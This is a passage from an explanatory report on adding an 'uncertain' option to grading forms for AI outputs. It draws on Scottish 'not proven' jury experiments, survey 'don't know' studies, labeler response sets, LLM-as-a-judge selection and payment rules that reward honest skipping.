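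That experiment also had a third group, whose only options were "proven" and "not proven". These jurors convicted about as rarely as those with three verdicts, and significantly less often than those choosing between guilty and not guilty. Some of the effect may therefore come from the word "proven", which directs attention to gaps in the prosecution's case, rather than from the number of options. One experiment with 70 to 80 people per group can't settle this, but it is a reason to test the effect of an "uncertain" option's label separately from the effect of offering the option at all.

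### What jurors meant by "not proven"

In the Scottish Government experiment, jurors with three verdicts gave different reasons for the two kinds of acquittal. Those who favored not proven mostly said the evidence fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, or that they couldn't choose between two competing accounts. Those who favored not guilty tended to believe the accused was innocent or a witness had lied. Jurors with only two verdicts had to use not guilty to express any of these views.

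This helps explain why "not guilty" lost so many votes. Once "not proven" was available, many jurors seem to have treated "not guilty" as a finding of innocence, though the law does not require proof of innocence for that verdict. An "uncertain" option on a grading form could have a similar effect if graders who would have passed an output for lack of evidence against it start to reserve "pass" for outputs they are sure are fine.

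Jurors often said that a not proven verdict was for cases where the defendant was probably guilty but the prosecution had not proved it. Hope and colleagues found, however, that people who chose not proven put the likelihood of guilt at only 52% on average, compared with 42% for those who chose not guilty, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Another fairly common mistake among jurors in the Scottish Government experiment was to think that prosecutors could retry someone after a not proven verdict but not after a not guilty one. A juror who believes this has some reason to move from guilty to not proven, because that verdict seems to leave the case open. This misunderstanding, which clearer instructions would remove, could therefore explain part of the fall in guilty votes. The researchers add that jurors seldom said anything definitely wrong about the verdict, partly because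 the law barely defined it.

One widely repeated figure is hard to interpret because two papers describe it differently. *Informing reform* (Curley, Munro and colleagues, 2021) reports that 92% of the jurors in Hope's research wrongly believed that a person acquitted as not proven would be treated differently from one found not guilty. *The Bastard verdict* describes the same 92% as expecting the person to suffer stigma. Jurors who expected stigma might have been right, so the figure may not show that they misunderstood the law.

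### How well the results carry over to real cases

The Scottish Government experiment used trials with balanced evidence, which limits what it can show about the size of the effect. Its researchers say it can indicate the direction in which a third verdict pushes jurors, but not how many real verdicts would change. If only one trial in three were this balanced and the option changed nothing in the rest, a ten-point fall in guilty votes in the balanced trials would be a fall of about three points across all trials. Similarly, a grading test made up only of borderline outputs would overstate the effect of an "uncertain" option on an ordinary batch.

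Mock juries also used the third verdict far more than real courts did. It made up 92% of acquittals by the three-verdict mock juries, but only 17% of all acquittals in Scottish courts in 2017–18, including trials without a jury. The share was higher for serious crimes, at 26% for homicide and 35% for rape and attempted rape. The Scottish Government researchers attribute the gap to their balanced scripts. The gap suggests a smaller effect in real trials, because a verdict that juries seldom return can't have replaced many convictions. This wouldn't hold if merely having the option also moved jurors from guilty to not guilty.

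In the assault trial, the share of jurors who favored a guilty verdict after deliberation was 25% with two verdicts available and 13% with three. In the rape trial, it was 37% with two and 30% with three. Only the fall in the assault trial was statistically significant, but falls of 12 and 7 points, each from about 430 jurors, are too close together to show that the effect differed between the trials. Campaigners blamed not proven above all for acquittals in rape cases, and the experiment leaves open whether the third verdict matters less in those cases.

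The mock jurors' verdicts had no real consequences. The researchers reported that the volunteers argued in earnest, but a real juror who fears convicting an innocent person or freeing a dangerous one might use the third verdict differently. This difference matters less when applying the results to graders of AI outputs, whose decisions rarely have such serious consequences.

### How the unanimity rule added to the effect

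Deliberation reduced support for a guilty verdict, but almost entirely in juries that had to try for unanimity. If these juries had not agreed after 70 minutes, the judge allowed them to return a verdict with up to two members dissenting.

| Voting rule | Verdicts | Guilty before | Guilty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Two | 37% | 36% |
| Simple majority | Three | 28% | 29% |
| Unanimity | Two | 40% | 25% |
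| Unanimity | Three | 27% | 14% |

The unanimity rule lowered support for guilty by 15 points in juries with two verdicts and by 13 in juries with three. The gap in support between two-verdict and three-verdict juries existed before deliberation and stayed about the same afterwards, whichever rule applied. The effects of the unanimity rule and the third verdict therefore roughly added up, so support for guilty ended lowest in three-verdict juries that had to be unanimous.

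It was lowest in 12-person juries with three verdicts and a unanimity rule, where it fell from 23% to 3%, or about three people out of 95. In the matching juries with two verdicts, it ended at 21%. But in 15-person juries under the unanimity rule, the final gap was only 6 points (29% against 23%). Each of these groups contained just eight juries, so much of the drop to 3% may be due to chance.

Most juries (51 of 64) began with a majority for acquittal, so the jurors under pressure to give way were usually those who wanted to convict. Majorities for conviction seem to have been less successful at winning over the other jurors. Of the six juries that had to be unanimous and began with a majority for guilty, only one convicted and five hung. Of the 25 that had to be unanimous and began with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted and one hung. Earlier jury research also found that deliberation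 tends to favor leniency.

Some evidence suggests that jurors used the not proven verdict as a compromise, as its critics complain. Among juries that had three verdicts and had to be unanimous, support for not proven rose from 51% to 72% during deliberation, while not guilty fell from 22% to 13% and guilty fell by a similar amount. Two of these 16 juries hung, compared with five of the 16 that had two verdicts. However, seven hung juries are too few to show a real difference, and jurors may have just joined the largest group, since not proven was already the most popular verdict. Juries rarely discussed at any length what not proven meant, even when they returned it.

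### Abolition, and the lack of results so far

The Scottish Parliament voted 71 to 46 to abolish the verdict (King, *From three verdicts to two*), and the bill received Royal Assent on 30 October 2025. Under Part 6 of the Act, *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), a full jury of 15 needs at least 10 votes to convict, up from 8, and must otherwise return a verdict of not guilty. Both changes took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to any jury trial in which the court had not read the indictment to the jury before then.

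In *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the Law Society of Scotland defended the old verdict as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice and said that Parliament had raised the majority needed to convict in response to such concerns. In an earlier survey of 78 legal professionals by Curley, Munro and colleagues, 60% of those who answered the question wanted to keep not proven. As a group, the legal professionals ranked a choice between "proven" and "not proven" above the three-verdict system, and a choice between "guilty" and "not guilty" last.

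The mock-jury results suggest that removing the third verdict would raise convictions, while the higher majority should lower them. A rough calculation shows how the two could offset each other. Suppose that 15 jurors vote independently and without deliberating in a trial as balanced as those in the films, and that each favors guilty with the probability that the Scottish Government experiment found:

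| Rules | Chance that each juror favors guilty | Chance of a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts, 8 votes needed | 28% | 3% |
| Two verdicts, 8 votes needed | 38% | 17% |
| Two verdicts, 10 votes needed | 38% | 2% |

In this example, abolition alone would multiply convictions by five, but the two reforms together would slightly lower the conviction rate. Real juries deliberate and most trials are less balanced, so these figures aren't a forecast. They do show that the third verdict could have affected convictions even if the conviction rate stays the same after January 2026.

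Searches of news coverage up to December 2026 found no conviction figures for trials under the new rules. In January 2026, the Scottish Government introduced measures to allow more detailed research into jury deliberations. Researchers may now learn more about how real juries reach a verdict, but they can no longer observe new juries choosing between guilty, not guilty and not proven.

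## What "don't know" options did in survey experiments

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. In the usual experiment, they ask two random halves of a sample the same questions but offer the option to only one half. These experiments are closer than "not proven" verdicts to a grading scheme that treats "uncertain" as neutral, because "don't know" counts for neither side, whereas "not proven" was an acquittal.

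### Two explanations for the missing answers

Fewer people take a side when a survey offers a "don't know" option. One explanation is that the people who switch to it never had an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse developed this idea from a survey that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed their answers between interviews, yet the overall percentages hardly moved. Answers given four years apart also matched about as well as answers given two years apart. If people were gradually changing their minds, the match should have weakened over time. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the long argument that followed Converse's work.

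Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest picked an answer at random each time. He called these random answers *non-attitudes*. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, and their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. The model fitted almost perfectly on the question of whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On other questions, some of the changes may have been real. Later researchers reanalyzed the same interviews and attributed most of the inconsistency to vague questions. Smith thought that opinions ranged along a continuum from firm ones to those that people made up on the spot.

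The psychologist Jon Krosnick offered a different explanation. People often give an acceptable answer with little thought, which he called *satisficing*, when working out their best answer would take effort. "Don't know" is an easy answer, so people may choose it even when they have an opinion or could form one with a little thought.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| | The option removes guesses | The option lets people skip the work |
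|---|---|---|
| Split between the two sides, among those who answer | Moves away from 50–50, if guesses are random | Stays the same |
| Quality of answers when the option is missing | Worse | No worse |
| Who chooses the option | People who know little about the topic | People who are tired, unmotivated or find the question hard |

The last row is the least useful for telling them apart, because people who know little about a topic also tend to find questions about it hard.

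### Opinions about obscure bills

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about two bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have had a real opinion on them. One version of each question asked only whether people favored or opposed the bill. The other version, as Smith quotes it in *Educated Don't Knows*, ended "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" Adding that ending reduced the share of people who gave an opinion from between 26% and 31% to 10% or less. Satisficing can't explain much of this drop, since hardly any of these people had a real opinion to withhold.

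Some of the made-up opinions weren't random, though. One of the bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation, but many people seem to have inferred from its name that it would curb inflation, and supported it for that reason. Guesses based on a clue like this can all lean the same way, so removing them could shift the balance of opinion in either direction.

In ordinary surveys, people who hadn't finished high school typically failed to give an opinion two to three times as often as people with a college education. On the obscure bills, the less educated group gave opinions more often than the college-educated group, perhaps because they felt more pressure to hide that they didn't know. Offering a "don't know" option almost closed the gap, to 1.6 percentage points or less on each of three obscure or invented bills.

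Schuman and Presser used the term "floaters" for people who take a side when a question doesn't offer "don't know" but say "don't know" when it does. Smith reports that their experiments typically found 20 to 25 floaters per 100 people. In a similar test in the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 4.7% of people didn't place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when the question didn't mention "don't know", and 22.4% didn't when it did. On questions like this, floaters could be guessers or satisficers.

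### An option in the question or a question beforehand

Survey designers can also ask about uncertainty in a separate *filter question*. In 1960, the interviewers in Converse's survey read out a statement and asked, "Do you have any opinion on this or not?" Only people who said yes were then asked whether they agreed or disagreed. With a filter, people decide whether they have an opinion before they choose an answer, while a "don't know" option in the question itself lets them weigh it against the other answers. People in a hurry may also say no to a filter to skip the next question.

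Van de Maat (2019), in *Public opinion without opinions*, compared these formats in three Dutch online panels. Some people had to answer, some could skip a question without any prompt to do so, some saw a "don't know" option, and in two panels some got a filter question. The average rates of non-response were:

| Format | Share giving no opinion |
|---|---|
| Could skip | 1–2% |
| "Don't know" option | 9–14% |
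| Filter question | 5% in one panel, 18% in the other |

In one panel, fewer people answered "don't know" with the filter than with the option (5% against 10%), but in the other, twice as many did (18% against 9%). Van de Maat could not tell why the results differed, because the panels also differed in their members, rewards and the formats people were used to.

Opinions among those who answered hardly changed. On a seven-point scale about European unification, for example, average scores differed by at most 0.7 points across all formats and panels. Two panels consisted of volunteers who did not represent the Dutch public, but random assignment within each panel still made the comparison between formats fair.

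### The case for leaving the option out

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) made the most influential argument against offering "don't know", in *The impact of "no opinion" response options on data quality*. They analyzed nine experiments in three household surveys, conducted in person or by phone around 1990. People were more likely to choose the option if they had less education, the question came late in the survey, they could answer secretly, or they put little effort into answering.

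The effects of question order and effort fit satisficing best, since people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions. The other two results are harder to interpret. Less educated people may find the questions more work, or they may know less about the issues. Answering in secret removes both the pressure to make an effort and the embarrassment of admitting ignorance.

The team then tested the quality of the answers. If leaving out the option had added many random answers, people's answers would have been less consistent over time and less responsive to a change in the question that ought to affect them. The team found neither effect. If the extra answers were about as good as the rest, offering the option only discarded usable opinions. Many survey organizations followed the advice to leave out "don't know", and this became standard for questions about attitudes.

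### Eight political issues in an online survey

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested the advice again in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, with 4,810 Americans from an online panel. They asked each person whether they supported or opposed a policy on each of eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax (a tax on inherited wealth). Only a random half saw a "don't know" option, but everyone could skip questions.

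Without a "don't know" option, people skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. With it, they skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times, or on 15% of questions. On the estate tax, 38.5% of people chose the option, as did 20% on capital gains tax, but only about 6% to 13% chose it on the other issues. Average support for the policies fell from 67.3% without the option to 58.8% with it.

But opposition fell too. When Elkjær and Wlezien compared only the people who took a side on each issue, support moved away from 50–50 by an average of one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The largest change, three points on COVID vaccine mandates, was the only statistically significant one.

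The researchers also asked five factual questions about politics. Among the 18% of people who got none or one right, the shifts were sometimes much larger. The "don't know" option moved this group's support away from an even split by 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill and 7.2 points on abortion. On the estate tax, they were almost evenly divided without the option, but with it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Support barely changed on any of these issues among people who got four or five right. But on three of the eight issues, including capital gains tax, the low-scoring group did not shift in the expected direction either.

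On the infrastructure bill and abortion, the shifts caused by offering "don't know" also changed whether low scorers or high scorers appeared more supportive.

People who answered when a "don't know" option was available were more confident, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence that the option filters out people without real opinions, because satisficing wouldn't obviously raise confidence. But average confidence would rise without anyone becoming surer if the least confident people chose "don't know", just as graders' accuracy rises when they set aside hard items. Some of those people may have had weak opinions that they didn't bother to work out, which would also fit satisficing.

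### Why a large draw can produce a small shift

Some arithmetic explains how 15% of answers can disappear while the balance moves by one point. Suppose that a share $g$ of all respondents guess at random when they have to choose, so half of them support the policy. Let $m$ be the level of support among everyone else. Without the option, measured support is

$$s = (1-g)m + \tfrac{1}{2}g.$$

If the option removes all the guessers, and any satisficers who leave with them have the same average opinion as those who stay, measured support becomes $m$. The shift is therefore

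$$m - s = g\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Elkjær and Wlezien use assumptions like these to estimate that 37% of those who would have chosen "don't know" guessed when they had no such option, while the other 63% had a real preference. The estimate is 73% for people who knew little about politics and 4% for those who knew most. If true support for a policy is 70%, their estimates imply these shifts:

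| Group | Would choose "don't know" | Share of those who guess | Guessers in the whole group | Shift in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 15% | 37% | 5.6% | 1.1 points |
| Low knowledge | 22.5% | 73% | 16.4% | 3.3 points |
| High knowledge | 10.7% | 4% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |

The formula also shows why a stable balance of opinion is weak evidence against guessing. If the public is split 50–50, random guesses don't move the result, however many people guess. Even at 70% support, the result would shift by only three points if everyone who would have chosen "don't know" had guessed. The average shift of one point has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 points, so the share of these people who guessed could be from zero to about three-quarters.

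### How the newer results change the older advice

The older advice came from interviews in which people could tell the interviewer that they didn't know, even when the question didn't mention that option. In one large collection of mostly phone surveys, about 4% of people gave this answer to the median question. Online, the equivalent is to skip the question, which hardly anyone does. Leaving out a "don't know" option therefore comes closer to forcing a choice online than it did in interviews.

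Elkjær and Wlezien's survey asked three of its questions both with and without a "don't know" option. One participant, who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax, wrote to complain that they had "no idea at all what to answer" when the option was gone.

On familiar issues, the older advice to leave out a "don't know" option is fairly sound. Few people choose the option, most who do probably have an opinion, and the balance of opinion stays about the same with or without it. Leaving it out also keeps the sample larger. Losing 15% of answers widens the margin of error by about 8%, and losing 38.5%, as on the estate tax, widens it by about 28%. On obscure issues, especially among people who know little about them, leaving the option out can add enough guesses to distort the result.

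In the newer results on the estate tax, capital gains tax and vaccine mandates, one side had a majority of all respondents without a "don't know" option but lost it when the option was available. Looking only at the balance between the two sides would miss this change. The accuracy of a headline such as "most Americans support repeal" would have depended on the question format. An "uncertain" option could similarly change whether a model passes a grading scheme that fails it if more than a fixed share of *all* its outputs receive an adverse verdict.

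### Middle answers that mean "don't know"

Many surveys have no "don't know" option but offer a middle answer, such as "neither agree nor disagree". In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) asked 3,113 people in Britain one question each, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked anyone who chose the middle answer whether their opinion was "right in the middle" or they didn't really have one. After the team sorted the unclear replies, 69% to 84% of middle answers, depending on the question, meant that the person had no opinion.

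These hidden "don't knows" were more common among people who said they were interested in the subject. When asked about the European Commission, 46% of people who hid a "don't know" in the middle answer said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who openly said "don't know". The researchers concluded that people who feel they ought to have an opinion use the middle answer to save face. Satisficing would predict the opposite, because interested people should be more willing to try.

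In a second survey, the team tested the obvious remedy by adding "don't know" to the printed card of answers for a random half of respondents. On the European Commission, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but the middle answer stayed at 24–25%. All the extra "don't knows" came from people who would otherwise have taken a side. Of the 117 people who still chose the middle answer, 87 turned out to have no opinion. On genetically modified food, the option made no clear difference to how many people chose "don't know" or the middle answer.

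Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) describes a different result in Australia. When people compared Chinese universities with those in other wealthy countries, 47% rated them "average" if there was no "not sure" option, and 33% did if there was one. Most of these people answered online, while the British respondents had to tell an interviewer in person that they didn't know, which may have been harder. "Average" is also a more definite answer than "neither", so people without an opinion may have been more willing to give it up. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which of these reasons matters.

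In the United States, Pew tested an option for people who had "never heard of" a foreign leader. For the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, it had a large effect on the two moderate answers:

| Answer | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| Some confidence | 34% | 20% |
| Not too much confidence | 42% | 25% |

When the survey offered a "don't know" option, respondents chose each moderate answer about 40% less often. The balance between the moderate answers barely changed, with "some confidence" making up 45% of them without the option and 44% with it. The shares choosing the stronger answers, "a lot of confidence" and "no confidence at all", stayed about the same. Comparisons between countries also stayed mostly the same, and Pew Research Center was inclined to offer the option in future online surveys.

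A "don't know" can also come from someone who knows the issue well but is torn. In the studies Smith reviewed, often between a third and a half of people without a definite opinion were torn in this way. When Converse's survey offered two such options, less educated people were more likely to choose "no opinion" and better educated people were slightly more likely to choose "not sure, it depends". A grading form with a single "uncertain" box would mix people who are torn with people who have no opinion.

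### What carries over to grading

The surveys suggest that a neutral "uncertain" option may take many verdicts without much changing the balance between the two sides. But in the Scottish Government's jury experiment, "not proven" took a much larger share of votes from not guilty than from guilty, probably because it was also an acquittal. "Don't know" in a survey is equally far from both answers. On a grading form, "uncertain" will probably draw more evenly from pass and fail if graders believe it has no consequence for the output, and less evenly if they know it counts as a pass.

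A "don't know" option is less likely to draw evenly from the other answers when one of them is uncomfortable to give. Smith describes "don't know" as a halfway house for people whose real opinion is socially unacceptable, and Elkjær and Wlezien cite earlier research that found this kind of bias in questions about racial integration. A human labeler may similarly find it unpleasant to call an answer racist or dishonest and choose "uncertain" instead. The option would then draw more from adverse verdicts than from favorable ones.

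The small shifts in these surveys may also be a poor guide to grading when violations are rare. Support for the policies averaged about two-thirds, which is fairly close to 50%, so random guesses could not distort it much. Suppose instead that only 5% of a model's outputs break a rule, and that graders guess at random on 5.6% of outputs, the same share as in the survey. The formula gives a forced-choice violation rate of 7.5%, which is one and a half times the true rate. Adding an "uncertain" option that removed those guesses would lower the rate among decided outputs to 5%, even if graders had not become more lenient.

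Graders may not guess at random. If they pass every output they can't judge, the forced-choice rate in this example would be 4.7%, and adding the option would slightly raise the rate among decided outputs. Designers can find out which way their graders lean by including some outputs that nobody could judge from the information on the form, much as Schuman and Presser did with their obscure bills. The share of these outputs that graders flag under the forced choice shows how they guess, and the share they still flag when given the option shows how much guessing remains.

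## Offering the option to human labelers

Human labelers are paid to judge hundreds of items in a row, and someone often checks their work. These conditions affect how they use an "uncertain" option. But a designer first has to decide what the option means, because labelers may be unable to choose a label for different reasons.

### Four reasons to choose "uncertain"

A labeler may be uncertain because evidence is missing, the criterion is ambiguous, the two sides are evenly balanced, or the labeler lacks the skill to judge. Two invented items show how each problem can arise. In the first, labelers must mark a comment under a news story, "Typical. Your lot ruin everything", as toxic or not toxic. In the second, they must mark a chatbot's claim, "This drug cuts the risk of stroke by 30%", as correct or incorrect.

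| Reason | Toxic comment | Factual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The labeler can't see who "your lot" are | The form doesn't include the study |
| Ambiguous criterion | The rule doesn't cover insults between rival football fans | The rule doesn't say whether 27% is close enough to 30% |
| Balanced sides | The thread contains signs of both teasing and real hostility | Two equally good trials disagree |
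| Lack of skill | The labeler doesn't know the slang in the thread | The labeler can't read the trial's statistics |

A single "unsure" box would record the same answer in all eight cases, so the developer would not know whether to attach the study, rewrite the rule or find a labeler with medical training. Two tasks could each have 15% "unsure" answers and need different repairs.

Researchers make similar distinctions but don't always use the same words. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task "ambiguous" if it lacks context and "vague" if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) includes separate interview questions about labels that seemed ambiguous, subjective, or impossible because there was too little information.

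Some labeling forms also make the distinction. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported claims in AI-written text, four freelancers labeled factual claims against source documents. Their options included "Conflicting Evidence with No Clear Resolution" and "I Don't Understand the Claim", each of which made up 1.6% of labels. The researchers excluded the "I Don't Understand the Claim" labels from their analysis, which they couldn't have done with a single "uncertain" option.

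### A form that separates ties from doubt

When labelers compare two responses, A and B, the form also has to separate ties from doubt. It could offer these answers:

| Answer | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| A is better, or B is better | One response is better overall |
| Tie | You have compared them and neither is better |
| Depends on the criterion | A is better on one reasonable reading of the instructions, and B on another |
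| Cannot judge | You can't tell which is better, even though the instructions are clear |

Anyone who chooses "cannot judge" would then pick a reason: information is missing, the evidence conflicts, or the subject is outside their knowledge. Suppose response A says that a drug works, response B says that it doesn't, and two equally good trials disagree. At least one response is probably wrong, so the labeler should choose "cannot judge" rather than a tie and give conflicting evidence as the reason. The follow-up question also makes "cannot judge" less attractive to someone in a hurry, because choosing it takes at least as many clicks as giving a verdict.

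The form can include a separate question about whether each response is good enough to use. This would distinguish a tie between two bad responses from a tie between two good ones.

### Letting labelers record every reasonable verdict

A well-defined "maybe" records the rating indeterminacy that a forced choice hides. Guerdan and colleagues also propose a *response set* in the published version of their work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). Labelers tick every verdict they find reasonable. With two verdicts, this collects the same information as offering "maybe", because "maybe" means the same as ticking both boxes. On longer scales, a response set collects more information. A labeler can tick boxes in 3 ways with two verdicts, 7 ways with three and 31 ways with five, not counting a blank form. On a five-point scale, a single "maybe" can't show whether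 the labeler was hesitating between 4 and 5 or between 1 and 5.

The same problem affects comparisons. Guerdan and colleagues suggest a clearly defined "tie" as the equivalent of "maybe", but a labeler who thinks either response could reasonably win doesn't necessarily think the two are equal. The form above therefore has a separate "depends on the criterion" option.

People who are told to tick everything that applies tend to stop at the first plausible answer, according to survey research cited in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026). The researchers therefore had 480 people identify images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9 separately. Designers can also ask about each verdict separately, with questions such as "Would 'toxic' be a reasonable label?" and "Would 'not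 toxic' be a reasonable label?"

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes a finer-grained version, in which annotators rated each of five possible answers to a mental healthcare question from 0 to 100. By contrast, Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numbers because people are poor at quantifying their own uncertainty.

Response sets show which verdicts a labeler finds reasonable but not why. Someone who knows nothing about strokes might tick both "correct" and "incorrect", and so might an expert who finds the rule unclear. Asking labelers why they chose both is therefore still useful.

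### What a forced verdict hides

Suppose that 100 people label the football comment and 40 of them choose "toxic" under a forced choice. Any of these (invented) groups could produce that result:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Of these, forced to "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Group 3 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 12 |

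In the first group, 40 people consider "toxic" a reasonable label, compared with 70 in the second and 88 in the third. A platform that removes comments when at least half of labelers consider "toxic" reasonable should keep this one in the first case and remove it in the other two. The forced-choice data can't show which case applies, and hiring more labelers would only measure the 40% more precisely.

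Guerdan and colleagues prove in general that infinitely many mixtures of opinion fit the same forced-choice results unless the form has an answer for every possible response set.

This also causes trouble when developers check an AI judge against people. Suppose that 10% of people find only "toxic" reasonable, 30% find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 60% find both reasonable. When forced to choose, one in five of those who find both reasonable picks "toxic", so 22% of people pick it overall. Judge A's ratings show the same 10/30/60 split when a developer runs it repeatedly, but when it rates both verdicts reasonable and is forced to choose, it outputs "toxic" four times in five, for a total of 58%. Judge B never rates both verdicts reasonable and outputs "toxic" 22% of the time.

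| | "Toxic" is reasonable | Says "toxic" when forced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 22% |
| Judge A | 70% | 58% |
| Judge B | 22% | 22% |

A developer who compares forced choices will select Judge B, which appears to match people perfectly. But the platform with the 50% rule would then keep a comment that it would have removed if it had used Judge A or followed its own labelers' views.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using nine commercial AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. Judges selected by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier draft with eight models, a forced-choice ranking placed the best judge of toxicity second to last.

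The 31% is the worst case, and it depends on simulated human answers. The researchers asked each AI judge for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item, but the existing human labels were all forced choices. They therefore had to assume how often people who gave the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on the AI judges' own rates, which varied widely. On a fluency task, for example, the rate was 10% for one judge and 53% for another. How much developers lose in practice depends on how real labelers choose when they are unsure.

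Developers who already have forced-choice labels don't need to start again. In the experiments, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for about 100 items was enough to estimate how labelers choose when they are unsure but must pick one answer. Using that estimate to correct the forced-choice labels worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. The correction assumes that labelers resolve doubt in similar ways, which may not be true. Response sets also take more effort to fill in, so they may cost more.

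### Who says "unsure", and about what

*Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option* (Zhong, Tang and Zhou, 2015) reports detailed figures for individual labelers. Five people from the researchers' university labeled each of the same 1,000 tweets with one of four topics (jobs, music, a royal wedding and the killing of Osama bin Laden) or "I'm unsure". The tweet's hashtag determined the right answer.

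| Labeler | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Accuracy when they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 580 | 22 | 398 | 96% |
| 2 | 732 | 33 | 235 | 96% |
| 3 | 660 | 73 | 267 | 90% |
| 4 | 425 | 89 | 486 | 83% |
| 5 | 741 | 47 | 212 | 94% |

The two people who used "unsure" most were Labeler 4, who skipped 49% of the tweets and still made the most mistakes, and Labeler 1, who skipped 40% and made the fewest. A high "unsure" rate can therefore come from a cautious labeler or from one who finds the whole task hard. The option also didn't bring everyone up to the same accuracy.

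The labelers tended to be unsure about the same tweets. If labelers 1 and 2 had given their correct and unsure answers independently of each other, they would have matched on about 52% of tweets, but they matched on 76%. This suggests that many "unsure" answers were due to the tweet itself, probably because its text gave too little sign of its topic.

Other studies also find that labelers use the option mostly on difficult items. In *Learning with Unsure Responses*, Takeoka, Dong and Oyamada (2020) reported that about 10% to 30% of responses in real datasets were "unsure", and found that these items lay close to the boundary between categories. In the digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues, an average of 14% of labelers were unsure at least once about an ordinary handwritten digit, compared with 42% for computer-generated digits designed to be ambiguous. In *VeriTrail*, labelers agreed less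 on claims that some of them had said they were unsure about. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others were reasonable differences in interpretation.

Keeping labelers' uncertainty in the data can also help models trained on it. Pavlovic and colleagues trained small image classifiers either on the majority's answer or on the full spread of answers, including the "unsure" ones. On handwritten digits that labelers had disagreed about, one model's accuracy rose from 70% to 74–75% with the full spread. Counting "unsure" as much as a "yes" or half as much never changed the results by more than two percentage points, so most of the benefit came from recording that a second digit was possible rather than how sure people were.

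All the labelers in these studies had the option, so the results can't show how they would have answered under a forced choice. Zhong and colleagues compared labeling with and without the option, but with simulated labelers. They assumed that labelers outside their area of expertise would be right only 50% to 60% of the time if forced to answer, and would always say "unsure" if they could. The option greatly reduced wrong labels in the simulation, as those assumptions guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that real labelers are sometimes confident and wrong.

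Labeling tweet topics or digits also never requires a harsh verdict. These studies show that labelers generally use "unsure" sensibly, but they don't show whether people judging harm or dishonesty would use it to avoid a harsh verdict.

### Paying labelers to skip

Many online labelers earn money for each task they complete, so they answer questions even when they are unsure. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip those questions. The person who sets the task hides a few check questions with known answers among the rest and picks a confidence threshold $T$. Each labeler starts with a small bonus. For each check question, the rule multiplies the bonus by

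- $1/T$ if the answer is right
- 1 if the labeler skipped it
- 0 if the answer is wrong.

A labeler who is right with probability $p$ therefore expects answering to multiply the bonus by $p/T$, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering raises the expected bonus only if $p$ is greater than $T$. With a threshold of 50% and three check questions, the bonus could start at 10 cents and double with every right answer, up to 80 cents, but a single wrong answer would reduce it to zero.

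For a yes-or-no question, the threshold must be above 50%, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Under a payment rule with a 75% threshold, labelers should flag an output if they think it at least 75% likely to break the rule, pass it if they think this at most 25% likely, and choose "uncertain" otherwise. Someone who thinks the loan answer is 60% likely to break the rule should choose "uncertain", because flagging it would multiply their bonus by an expected 0.6/0.75 = 0.8.

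Losing everything over one mistake sounds harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that it follows from a mild requirement, which they call "no free lunch": labelers whose every attempted check answer is wrong should get the minimum payment. Take the minimum as zero. At a confidence of exactly $T$, answering and skipping must be equally attractive, so

$$T \cdot f(\text{right}) + (1-T) \cdot f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip}),$$

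where $f$ is the payment and the other answers stay fixed. Suppose a labeler has got one check question wrong and skipped the rest. The payment is zero by the "no free lunch" requirement. If the labeler had answered one of the skipped questions instead, the two possible payments would also have to average zero. Payments can't be negative, so both must be zero, even when the second answer is right. Repeating this step covers any number of right answers.

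A gentler rule could add up rewards instead of multiplying them, with full credit for a right answer, $T$ for a skip and nothing for a mistake. It would also make honest skipping worthwhile, but it pays careless workers much more. With a threshold of 75%, yes-or-no questions and a maximum bonus of 80 cents, the average payments would be:

| Behavior | Adding rewards | Multiplying, 3 check questions | Multiplying, 10 check questions |
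|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything correctly | 80 cents | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Skips everything | 60 cents | 34 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Guesses everything | 40 cents | 10 cents | Less than 0.1 cents |

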